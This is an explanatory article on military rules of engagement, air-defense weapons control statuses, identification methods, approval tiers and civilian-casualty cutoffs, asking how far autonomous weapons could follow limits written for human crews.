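# Weapons control status, rules of engagement and tiered engagement authority as limits on autonomous weapons

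## What are rules of engagement, and who issues them?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders or guidance from a competent authority on when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them, to ship captains and pilots as well as to soldiers on foot. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) quotes a plainer definition from Colonel Fred Green, that ROE lay down "who can shoot at what, with which weapons, when and where". Alongside ROE, air-defense crews follow control settings that fix how freely they may fire, and senior commanders keep some decisions for themselves. Militaries devised these limits for human beings, and it is an open question how far weapons that choose their own targets could follow them.

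### An unknown aircraft over the Red Sea

Late on 21 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. Their strike group, built around the carrier Harry S. Truman, had entered the Red Sea seven days before and had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of Yemen, hours earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. When the carrier's jets returned, the Gettysburg's crew mistook one for another missile and launched two SM-2 interceptors, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The interceptors destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet and narrowly missed a second. The aviators ejected and were rescued.

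Navy investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the 152-page investigation also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

The mission rules for such an operation are normally secret, but the standing US rules beneath them are partly public. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the 2005 text, which was still in force at the time. Under those rules, a unit commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit, and other US forces nearby, against a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). If the contact had been a cruise missile, holding fire would have breached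 that obligation.

The same rules list factors for commanders to weigh before firing on an airborne object in self-defense. The object may be hard to identify, by eye or electronically. It may be an airliner, a defector, a drone, a hijacked or derelict plane, or an aircraft that is lost or in distress. The rules say crews should identify an unknown contact by any means available, including radio, flight plans, electronic interrogation and the shape of its track, and should send a pilot to look when feasible. The list is not presented as complete, and it has no separate entry for friendly jets returning to base.

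The ship's weapons control status, the air-defense setting that determines how sure a crew must be before firing, would also have applied. But all of these limits depend on correct identification, and here the identification was wrong. That problem has not been solved. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that a US F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December 2026, and that the American command for the region blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

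### Law, policy and military need

ROE come from policy, military need and law, and Martins gives an example of each. The American order against using riot-control agents or herbicides first in war without the president's approval is a matter of policy; the United States did not think international law required that restraint. The common rule that a unit's artillery does not fire beyond a set line on the map comes from military need, because it keeps two headquarters from shelling the same ground. The instruction on the card that US troops carried in Panama, which put hospitals, churches, schools and museums off limits except in self-defense, comes from law. Many rules serve two or three of these purposes, and Martins notes that troops often cannot tell why a given rule exists.

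The legal source is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an operation.

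ROE may be stricter than this law but never looser. A government may, for instance, tolerate less incidental harm to civilians than the law would accept, but it cannot use ROE to make an unlawful attack lawful. The main public reference on the subject, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), states that policy direction gives no legal authority for force outside the law.

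In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told American generals and admirals that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". The legal site Just Security replied in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* that he had misunderstood what the rules are for. Hegseth can loosen many of them, since a new administration may want more or less restraint than the last, but no secretary can change the part that comes from the Geneva Conventions. A designer who built one year's rules of engagement into a weapon would include that year's policy along with the law, and only the law would be likely to last.

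### Self-defense and the mission

ROE treat force that soldiers use to defend themselves or others differently from force they use to carry out a task, such as destroying a bridge or taking a town. In the American system, mission rules can heavily restrict force used for a task, but they cannot remove a commander's right to defend the unit.

The handbook by Cole and colleagues sorts self-defense into four levels. Individual self-defense is a person's right to protect himself or herself. Unit self-defense is the right of the commander of a ship, battery or company to protect that unit and other units from the same country, and some countries also treat this as a duty. Protection of others covers specified people outside the force, though some national laws may not let troops use force to defend another country's citizens. National self-defense is a state's right under Article 51 of the United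 Nations Charter, and the top level of government decides whether to invoke it.

The American rules differ in places. A US commander may limit individual self-defense by unit members, because the standing rules treat it as part of unit self-defense when troops act together. Only the president or the secretary of defense may authorize the defense of designated foreign forces or civilians.

Force used in self-defense must be necessary and proportional. The Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement allows it only when peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist, or would not protect the force under threat. Proportional here means that the nature, duration and scope of the response should not exceed what is needed to stop the threat. The term has a different meaning in the law of armed conflict, where it concerns harm to civilians.

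When using force to accomplish a mission, US forces may attack members of a group on sight once the proper US authority has declared the group hostile, unless those members are surrendering or are unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* in the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes this as a shift from conduct to status, meaning that the basis for attack is who a person is rather than what they are doing. A machine firing on the basis of status would have to recognize members of the group, while one firing on the basis of conduct would have to predict what someone is about to do.

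In practice the two grounds can be hard to tell apart. A patrol that chases its attackers is defending itself as long as they remain a threat, but at some point the pursuit becomes an attack. Countries draw that line in different places, and a few do not regard self-defense as a matter for ROE at all.

### Orders, lists and cards

ROE differ from several related documents. A mission order assigns a task, such as taking a hill or escorting a convoy. ROE do not assign tasks or give tactical instructions. A targeting directive sets out how a headquarters picks, checks and approves targets. A no-strike list names places and objects, such as hospitals or embassies, that forces must not attack. ROE are more general permissions and prohibitions that apply to any target, including one that no planner foresaw.

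The full text of the rules of engagement is a classified appendix to the operations order. Lawyers, planners and often weapons specialists draft it, and the commander approves it and answers for it. American ground troops who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried a pocket-sized summary, and many people mistake such cards for the rules themselves. Martins counted as many as nine levels of command below the Joint Chiefs of Staff at which someone may add to the rules, and from the company downward they are typically passed on by word of mouth.

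A lot can go wrong as rules of engagement pass down to the troops. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries had contradictory rules and reacted tentatively as a truck bomb drove at their barracks, where 241 American service members died. Ten years later, an American soldier in Somalia killed an unarmed man who was running away, then claimed to have fired a warning shot that the rules allowed. To prevent both errors, Martins recommended training more than better drafting, because soldiers under fire fall back on what they have practiced repeatedly.

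The status of ROE also varies by country. In some countries they are lawful commands, and a soldier who breaks one has disobeyed an order, while in others they are guidance. A programmer would have to know which applies, because a command can be coded as a hard stop but there is no obvious way to code guidance.

### The chain of command and its gates

In the United States, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run operations in a region such as the Middle East, adapt them to their theater, and each commander below may add rules for his or her own unit. Senior commanders can delegate powers to junior ones or withhold them. A junior commander can tighten the rules but must ask higher command for permission to loosen them. American commanders who tighten rules that the secretary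 has approved must report it. In an alliance or a United Nations force, the governing body authorizes the rules with the agreement of the countries involved.

Many of these limits are gates, meaning rules or orders that must be in a given state, or that a named commander must change, before anyone may use force. A weapons control status is a gate because a crew can look up how it is set. A rule that the force commander has retained is also a gate. It stays inactive until that commander releases it, perhaps for one case or for a fixed time or area. The declaration that a group is hostile is a gate too.

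Other limits depend on judgment, not on a gate whose setting can be looked up. Under the US standing rules, whether a pilot has shown hostile intent depends on all the facts known at the time, and people at any level of command may have to decide. Proportionality works the same way. The Gettysburg's case counts against neatly dividing the work so that machines handle the gates and people make the judgments, because a crew can know exactly how each gate is set and still be wrong about the aircraft.

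Systems of ROE also differ in what they allow when no rule covers a case. The American standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no one has restricted. Under the model rules by Cole and colleagues, commanders must instead assume that they have no authority beyond individual and unit self-defense where the ROE give no guidance. People can work under either default, but for a machine the default would determine what it does in every situation its designers did not foresee.

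### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The person who activates it may have chosen the area, the hours and the types of target, but no one approves individual shots.

In air-defense manuals, a battery in autonomous operation is one that has lost contact with higher command and fights alone, under its last orders and whatever standing rules apply to that situation. Its human crew decides when to fire, so the rules for autonomous fire units that turn up in a keyword search are not rules for robots. A weapon that picks its own targets and then loses its radio link is autonomous in both senses, and no commander can give or withdraw its permission to fire until the link comes back.

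### Why most of the rules are secret

States generally classify ROE for real operations at the same level as the plan they belong to, because an enemy who knew exactly what would draw fire could stay just short of it or strike where the rules restrict the defender's response.

The censored American text keeps the general definitions of self-defense, which the Pentagon left unclassified partly so that it could share them with allies. It also keeps the headings "Aircrews may engage an airborne object" and "Area air defense commanders may direct engagement when", but the conditions that should follow are deleted. So is the passage on who may declare a force hostile. The legal ground for the deletions was an exemption for military plans, weapons and operations.

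Secrecy causes problems even for the people who use the rules. Dennis Mandsager of the US Naval War College, who began the Sanremo project, found that officers at multinational courses either knew little about ROE or knew a national set they could not discuss. Officers and lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States spent three years drafting an unclassified substitute that any country could use. Almost all of their reviewers still thought real rules had to stay secret.

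Outsiders therefore work from model rules, training manuals such as the Army's legal handbook, the scholarship of former insiders like Martins, and investigations. Investigations often come out only after something has gone badly wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command released the Gettysburg findings on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown, along with reports on three other accidents from the same deployment.

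## How do weapons hold, tight and free work in air defense?

The weapons control status that governs an air-defense crew's fire has three settings: hold, tight and free. The US Army defines them in its main air-defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), in words taken from *JP 3-01*, the manual on air and missile threats that all the American services share:

- Weapons hold is the strictest. Units may fire only in self-defense or "when ordered by proper higher authority".
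- Weapons tight is the usual setting. Units may fire only at targets "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE".
- Weapons free is the least restrictive. Units may fire at "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE".

Both manuals have newer editions. The joint edition is dated April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The Army edition is from August 2025 and is listed in Missile Defense Briefing's *Field Manual FM 3-01 U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2025).

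### Who has to prove what

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how a crew may treat unidentified aircraft. Under tight, the crew must hold fire until someone identifies the aircraft as hostile, while under free, it may fire unless someone identifies the aircraft as friendly.

Suppose a battery is tracking twenty aircraft. Its operators have identified ten as friendly and four as hostile, but cannot identify the other six. Under weapons hold, the crew may not fire at any of them unless it is attacked or higher command orders it to fire. Under weapons tight, it may fire at the four hostile aircraft. Under weapons free, it may also fire at the six unidentified ones. If two of those six are enemy bombers and the other four are friendly jets with broken transponders, the crew would have to let the bombers through under tight and could shoot down the friendly jets under free.

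The commander's choice of setting therefore determines which mistake to risk. In the joint manual's example, enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attack simultaneously in large numbers, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. It may then be necessary to accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to keep a single "leaker" from reaching its target.

Read literally, the short definition of weapons free would allow a crew to shoot down an airliner it has correctly recognized, because the airliner is neutral, not friendly. Human crews correct for this without thinking about it. The law of armed conflict forbids the shot, and the words "in accordance with current ROE" bring in whatever the rules say about neutrals. A programmer who coded only the one-line definition would leave out both the law and the ROE.

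A crew at weapons hold may still fire at an aircraft that is attacking it, because the right of self-defense applies under every status. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on how bases can defend themselves, notes that this right may or may not extend to protecting others, and that commanders normally decide this in the special instructions for an operation.

### White, yellow and red

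Air defense warnings describe how likely an attack is. White means that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The area air defense commander, whom the overall commander puts in charge of air defense across a theater, sets the baseline warning level. This officer is usually the head of the theater's air forces.

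On a warning, troops take shelter, vehicles spread out and crews go to their stations. Permission to fire comes from the weapons control status, which commanders set separately. A base could be at warning red for incoming ballistic missiles while its batteries are at weapons hold for aircraft because friendly bombers are landing. A crew that took red as permission to fire could shoot at those bombers. *FM 3-01* also allows different warnings for aircraft and missiles at the same time.

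A third setting, the alert state, determines how many people and how much equipment must be ready to fire and whether radars should be transmitting. The senior air-defense artillery commander sets it in coordination with the area commander. The alert state does not authorize firing either.

A theater-wide warning color can be too general for a single company. The undated Army course text *Establish Air Attack Warning System* therefore adds local air defense warnings, which describe the threat to a particular part of the battlefield and require specific reactions from units there. Commanders must set out those reactions in advance in their units' standing procedures.

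### Who sets the status, and for what

The area air defense commander declares a control status for a particular area and time, or delegates that power to a subordinate. Lower commanders may raise the warning level in their own area but may not lower it. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a manual for troops who are not air-defense specialists, adds that they need the area commander's approval even to raise it.

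The published definition of weapons control status has no one-way rule like the one for warnings. The general American principle that junior commanders may tighten rules but not loosen them partly fills this gap. Under that principle, a battery commander at free could tell crews to wait for hostile identification, but one at hold could not move to tight without delegated authority. Because raising a warning makes a crew readier to fight while tightening a status makes it slower to shoot, software that applied the warning rule to control status could let junior commanders loosen a status but not tighten it.

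A crew may have several statuses at once, because commanders can set them by weapon system, block of airspace or type of target. According to the U.S. Army, air-defense planners typically recommend separate statuses for airplanes, helicopters, missiles and drones. A battery could be free for ballistic missiles, tight for drones and hold for helicopters, with stricter statuses in the corridor that friendly transports use, and all of these could change at dusk. The statuses also apply to small arms, so a rifle platoon needs to know them before shooting at a helicopter.

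The rules differ by target because some targets are easier for a crew to identify than others. A ballistic missile has a distinctive path, and the Army advises basing the rules for it on trajectory. Airplanes are harder to identify because both sides in a war may fly the same model.

### How a crew decides what it is looking at

Under both weapons tight and weapons free, whether a crew may fire depends on what it believes the contact is. American doctrine has two types of methods for identifying contacts.

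Positive identification relies on observing the object itself, either by eye or with sensors that pick up its emissions or recognize its shape. Matching a radar contact to an authenticated position report from a pilot or controller also counts. Friendly aircraft also carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and pilots set them wrongly.

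Procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft is following airspace rules. Planners publish corridors, altitudes, headings and times for friendly flights. A crew assumes that an aircraft following these rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. This requires no signal from the aircraft, but a lost or damaged friendly plane looks like an intruder, and an enemy who learns the corridors can fly down one.

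Crews sometimes extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which *JP 3-01* calls "guilt by association". This can lead them to treat a friendly jet as hostile because it strayed near an enemy formation, or an enemy as friendly because it is flying close behind friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries, warships with the Aegis combat system and aircraft carriers can also identify aircraft automatically. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but *JP 3-01* warns that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy.

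Commanders issue hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew or its headquarters may declare a contact hostile. In *FM 3-01*'s examples, an airplane or helicopter may qualify if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to give a proper friendly code. A drone may qualify merely by watching friendly forces. Ballistic missiles and large rockets generally count as hostile from the start.

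The criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile can change what a control status means in practice. If failing to give a friendly code is enough, a crew under weapons tight may fire at any plane with a dead transponder, which is almost what weapons free would allow. If the criteria require a visual sighting, weapons tight becomes far stricter. Checking whether a machine obeyed "weapons tight" therefore requires knowing which criteria it was using.

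Identification authority is the power to apply the criteria. It normally stays at the highest level of command able to manage engagements, though short-range units usually receive it. According to the joint manual, any tactical commander who receives it must be able to apply the criteria in real time.

### Permission, veto and lost contact

A control status determines which contacts a crew may fire at, and a separate setting, the mode of control, determines whether the crew must ask permission first.

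Under centralized control, the crew must request permission from a higher headquarters for each target. This is the normal mode for engaging aircraft, and commanders use it to reduce the chance of hitting friendly ones. Under decentralized control, the crew may fire on its own, within its rules of engagement and weapons control status. Headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly plane, spread the fire across several targets or stop two batteries from shooting at the same one. The manuals call this "management by exception". It is close to what sailors and engineers call control by negation, in which a subordinate goes ahead unless a superior says no.

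When headquarters is silent, a crew does not have permission to fire under centralized control but does under decentralized control. The crew then cannot tell from silence alone whether its superiors agree, are too busy to look or never received the air picture. Control by negation is a safeguard only if the person with the veto can see the target, has time to object and has a working communications link.

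The level of command that must approve a shot also depends on the target. In the joint manual's example, the smallest short-range units may decide to fire at drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries may decide to fire at ballistic missiles. A sector commander or higher normally decides whether to fire at enemy aircraft. A Patriot battery usually receives its orders to fire at aircraft over voice and data links. The crew of an Avenger, a truck that carries short-range Stinger missiles, more often looks at the aircraft, checks the control status that applies and decides.

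Headquarters can also intervene in a single engagement with a fire control order, whatever the weapons control status. Four of the terms are easy to confuse, and a machine that treated them all as "stop" would carry out some of them incorrectly. "Weapons hold" is a status that still allows self-defense, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" also stops the firing sequence against a target, but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" prevents Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles, from automatically engaging one specified target while in automatic mode.

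In autonomous operation, when the voice, data and chat links have all failed, the crew's commander takes full responsibility for the weapons. The last control status stays in force, so the crew does not return to hold unless someone has told it to. The U.S. Army has its units apply scheduled changes on time even after the links fail.

A crew that follows scheduled status changes after losing contact can end up with the wrong status. For example, headquarters might schedule a change from tight to free at 0600, once the last friendly helicopters are home. If the link fails at 0550, the helicopters run late and headquarters cancels the change, the crew won't hear of the cancellation and will go to free at 0600 with the helicopters still in the air. Keeping the old status instead would be dangerous if the schedule called for a change from free to tight, because the crew would stay at free. Planners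 can reduce these risks by preparing for lost links. Under the joint manual, they should set conditions for automatic permissions and transfers of authority before fighting starts.

Requiring permission for every shot also makes the command that grants it a target. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners believed that Iraqi air defenses could not work well without central direction, so they aimed to break the system as a whole instead of destroying every missile site. The joint manual reprints this account from an Air Force history of the war as a lesson in attacking enemy air defenses, but the lesson applies equally to one's own.

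### One unknown track under each setting

Suppose a battery guarding an airfield detects an object on radar 40 kilometers away. The object is flying low toward the runway at 250 knots, outside every published corridor, and does not answer the transponder challenge. It has not attacked anyone. It will arrive in a little over five minutes.

Assume also that the local hostile criteria require either an attack or a positive identification as an enemy. Silence and a strange route are not enough, so the track remains unknown, and the crew's options are as follows.

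| Status | Link working, centralized control | Link working, decentralized control | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No fire unless headquarters orders it | No fire unless headquarters orders it | No fire, and no new order can arrive |
| Tight | No fire; headquarters may identify the track as hostile and order an engagement | No fire until the track meets the hostile criteria | No fire until the crew itself finds that the track meets the criteria |
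| Free | Fire if headquarters approves the request | May fire unless headquarters objects | May fire, and headquarters cannot object |

Self-defense lets the crew fire in all nine cases if the track begins an attack run on the battery, and the crew should not fire in any of them if the track returns a valid friendly code. The settings matter in the minutes before either happens.

A crew at weapons hold that loses its link to headquarters cannot receive an order to fire, so an enemy bomber may get closer than it should. At weapons free, the crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft whose radio has failed, because headquarters can no longer order it to stop. At weapons tight, the crew follows the same rule as before but must identify aircraft without the radar pictures and flight plans that headquarters would have used.

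If the hostile criteria had counted a missing friendly code as sufficient, the crew at tight could have declared the track hostile almost at once, and the rows for tight and free in the table would look much alike. Crews working under settings like these have shot down airliners and friendly jets, often because identification failed.

### What counter-drone guidance changes

Small drones strain this system because they are hard to detect and leave little time to ask permission to fire. *FM 3-01*, the Army's 2020 air defense manual, gives the authority to engage small tactical drones to the lowest level that the rules allow, because units such as Avenger batteries cannot wait for approval to pass through the usual chain.

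The Air Force's April 2025 advisory encourages base commanders to plan for defending their bases against air attack. It calls it a common misconception among airmen that the Army alone is responsible for this. The advisory is not binding doctrine and expires after two years. Overseas, the area air defense commander may delegate control of warnings, weapons control statuses and fire control orders down to the tactical level. The individual services often receive authority to defend a single site, including against small drones. In the advisory's example, a base commander receives authority to use the base's own weapons inside a base defense zone. The zone extends only as far as those short-range weapons can reach and has its own procedures for entry, exit and identification.

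The status system applies less directly inside the United States. Unless the government has activated a war plan or the national leadership has given an order, base commanders act under federal law and the standing rules for the use of force, the domestic counterpart of rules of engagement. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can close the airspace above their bases. It has done so over the submarine bases at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington, where an aircraft entering the prohibited area triggers an alert to a security force with its own response plans. Federal law gives those forces specific authority to act against drones. The U.S. Air Force warns that coordination with local, state and federal agencies can delay a response if commanders have not prepared for it.

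ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), the services' shared tactical manual, covers counter-drone missions and the identification of air threats, but its appendices are on a classified network. The control settings that individual bases use against drones are not public.

More recently, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told senior officials in a memo dated 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", and to report each one to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The military must still carry out legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's lawyers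 through the task force's legal adviser.

The memo, as Vincent describes it, concerns approvals to buy, field and use equipment, and does not redefine hold, tight or free. It may still affect how often anyone gets permission to fire. An official who refuses a request now has to document the danger of refusing, and Vincent mentions no matching duty to document the danger of approving. The new requirement is a sensible correction where a base is under threat and the paperwork is slow. But the danger of approving is just as real over a base that flies its own drones or near a civilian airport, where someone still has to identify the drone.

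## Which commander may approve which use of force?

In the American military, a base commander may have the authority to shoot down a drone, but an air strike likely to kill many civilians has at times needed the president's approval. The standing rules of engagement set some of these approval levels, and limits adopted for a particular war set others.

### Reserved and open measures

The standing rules include a long list of supplemental measures, ready-made additions that permit or restrict a particular weapon, target, area or action for one mission. The list is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, by Army lawyers, reprints the unclassified text around it, which shows who may use which part.

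Measures 001 to 099 need the secretary of defense's approval. All measures up to 199 need approval from the president, the secretary or a combatant commander, so combatant commanders can presumably approve 100 to 199. Lower commanders may use measures 200 to 699 without asking for approval, unless a superior has withheld them. The text is inconsistent, however, because another paragraph gives this last range as 100 to 599.

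The reserved measures are mostly permissions for weapons and tactics that stay off limits until the president, the secretary or a combatant commander enacts the measure. The open measures are all restrictions, because the American rules permit any other lawful weapon or tactic unless someone restricts it. The Army's lawyers give the example of a task force commander whose superiors have not limited unobserved indirect fire, such as artillery fire at a spot that no friendly observer can see. If the commander wants tighter control of such fire, he or she can add the matching measure to the task force's own rules and issue them.

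Troops may therefore use an ordinary weapon that no message mentions, but not a reserved one. Software that read only the messages could not tell which weapons were reserved without the secret list. The default is different for land defense and support to civil authorities inside the United States, where any weapon or tactic that the standing rules for the use of force do not already approve needs the secretary's permission.

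### Commanders may tighten the rules but not exceed them

The model rules by Cole and colleagues include the American principle that commanders may tighten rules but not loosen them. They add that a commander who doubts that a rule suits the mission must immediately ask for a change or clarification.

A weapon cannot apply this principle simply by following the strictest instruction from any headquarters above it, because restrictions on the mission do not limit unit self-defense. If several headquarters each add restrictions out of caution, a company can end up with much less freedom than the secretary intended, which probably explains the American reporting requirement. Some senior commanders also limit their subordinates' power to tighten or loosen the rules.

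### How a change of rules travels

Cole and colleagues illustrate the messages for changing a rule with a fictional naval force that enforces United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. At the start, the force's captains may fire warning shots on their own authority. The commander of the operation keeps the authority to approve disabling fire, meaning shots intended to stop a ship. The commander of the whole multinational force, one level higher, keeps the authority to approve boarding a ship that refuses to cooperate.

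A retained rule is listed like any other, but the line after it begins with "AMPN", for amplification, and names the commander who holds the rule. A captain chasing a smuggler would have to ask that commander to release it by the quickest suitable means, with formal confirmation to follow.

Then warships from a neighboring country, Bravo, begin to harass the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea. The change goes through three messages:

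1. The operation's commander sends a rules of engagement request (ROEREQ) asking for two new rules. One would allow force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and the other would allow ships to enter Bravo's waters. A request must explain why the commander needs the rules and what will happen without them.
2. The force commander replies with an authorization (ROEAUTH). It grants the first rule and refuses the second, because the UN secretary-general is pursuing a diplomatic solution.
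3. The operation's commander issues an implementation message (ROEIMP) to the ships. At this stage he or she may add guidance, tighten a rule or withhold one that the force commander has just approved.

Each message carries a serial number and repeats every rule in force, so a ship needs to keep only the latest one. If a ship misses the latest message, it is working from old rules and its crew may not know it. The opening paragraph of the sample authorization mistakenly approves rule 20 C, which was already in force, while the list below it correctly gives 20 D. An officer would see what the sender meant, but software would need instructions on which one to follow.

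American requests also go up one level at a time, and any headquarters on the way may refuse them. The Army's lawyers advise special care when requesting measures reserved to the president or the secretary, because senior staffs have already considered those carefully. They also advise staying in touch with lawyers higher up, who sometimes point out that the unit already has the authority it wants. To avoid asking in the middle of a fight, planners should work out beforehand which rules a higher headquarters normally keeps for itself and which of those subordinates will need.

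### Estimating civilian harm

For air strikes and artillery, the level of approval required also depends on how many civilians the attack is likely to hurt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives the method for estimating that number.

The process starts with positive identification of the target and stops if that fails. An analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius based on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far it might miss. If no civilians or protected buildings lie inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next of five levels.

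Each level normally shrinks the hazard area by further restricting how the crew may attack, for example by requiring a guided bomb that explodes only after burying itself in the ground. The first three levels are meant to keep an unprotected person standing in the open below a 10 percent chance of serious wounds. The fourth assumes people are indoors, so it limits expected damage to nearby buildings to less than 1 percent. If a building is still too close, the fifth level estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, based partly on tables of how many people different kinds of places hold.

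Until 2018, the military compared its estimate of a strike's civilian casualties with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value in the rules of engagement. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes this value as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. A strike above the cutoff counted as "CDE 5-High" and went to higher command for special review. Some strikes with low estimates also went to higher command, such as those whose effects might cross a border.

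A higher commander could approve a strike above the cutoff. A strike below it was not automatically lawful, because whoever approved the attack still had to judge whether the expected harm was proportionate. A machine that held fire above the cutoff and fired below it would therefore have misapplied it in both cases.

### The numbers in use

The cutoff grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator drone cell watching Omar, told Defense Daily that a lawyer at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East and Afghanistan, stopped the strike because four unidentified people were standing nearby. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him. Some months later the command met to agree on numbers in advance, which by this account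 was meant to give commanders permission sooner. A commander with a limit of six who saw four bystanders could then go ahead without an argument.

Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gives several later figures from anonymous officials. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) gives one for Afghanistan.

| Campaign | Expected civilian casualties allowed before higher approval | Source |
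|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| War on Islamic State, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| War on Islamic State, April 2016 | Up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |

Both figures for the war on Islamic State can be true, because the higher one applied only in certain areas. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours.

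The Pentagon dropped the cutoff in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that officials had found it neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch organization PAX, also thought it served little purpose, because the military seldom checked its predictions against the number of people who actually died, which casts doubt on the estimates as well. When Garlasco worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old censuses.

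An airstrike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 exposed another weakness. A bomb with a delayed fuze killed two snipers on the second floor of a building and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's method expressly leaves out secondary explosions, people whose presence nobody could predict, and cannon and machine-gun fire from tanks and most aircraft.

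A cutoff is about as close as rules of engagement come to a condition that a computer could check. But the comparison is only as reliable as the collateral damage estimate, which depends on identifying the target correctly. According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

### The case for delegating

President Obama said in May 2013 that no lethal strike on a terrorist would go ahead without "near-certainty" that it would harm no civilians. PBS's *Civilian casualty standard eased* reports that, after the bombing of Islamic State began, the White House said this standard did not apply in Iraq and Syria. The head of Central Command had to approve strikes there that risked killing civilians. From late 2015, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign, could approve them. A coalition spokesman explained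 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* that MacFarland's deputy could too. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

The main argument for the change was speed, because a fleeting target may be gone before a higher headquarters answers. Most strikes in that war were against such targets, for example a machine gunner firing from a roof. Retired General David Deptula, who directed the air operations center in the opening weeks of the Afghan war, also argues that a cutoff of zero goes far beyond what international law requires, prolongs a war and gives an enemy like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That is plausible, but he gives no estimate of the lives lost through delay to compare with those the restriction saved.

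Gersten's experience suggests that some requests for higher approval achieved little. As a deputy commander in the Islamic State campaign, he sometimes woke the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, to request authority for a cutoff of 15. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", Gersten told Defense Daily. If that is right, the calls took time without changing any decision. Nobody counts the requests that officers decide not to make, but the need to call may still have reduced their number of requests, since an officer will probably not wake a four-star general for a doubtful target.

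### The case for holding authority higher

A commander on the spot usually doesn't know the whole political situation. In the model exchange, the officer at sea had good military reasons to enter Bravo's waters but might not have known what the secretary-general was negotiating. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the zero cutoff in Afghanistan had a similar basis, because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government.

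Supporters of the cutoff also believe it saved lives. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cutoff because it made officials discuss, before a campaign, how much harm they would accept.

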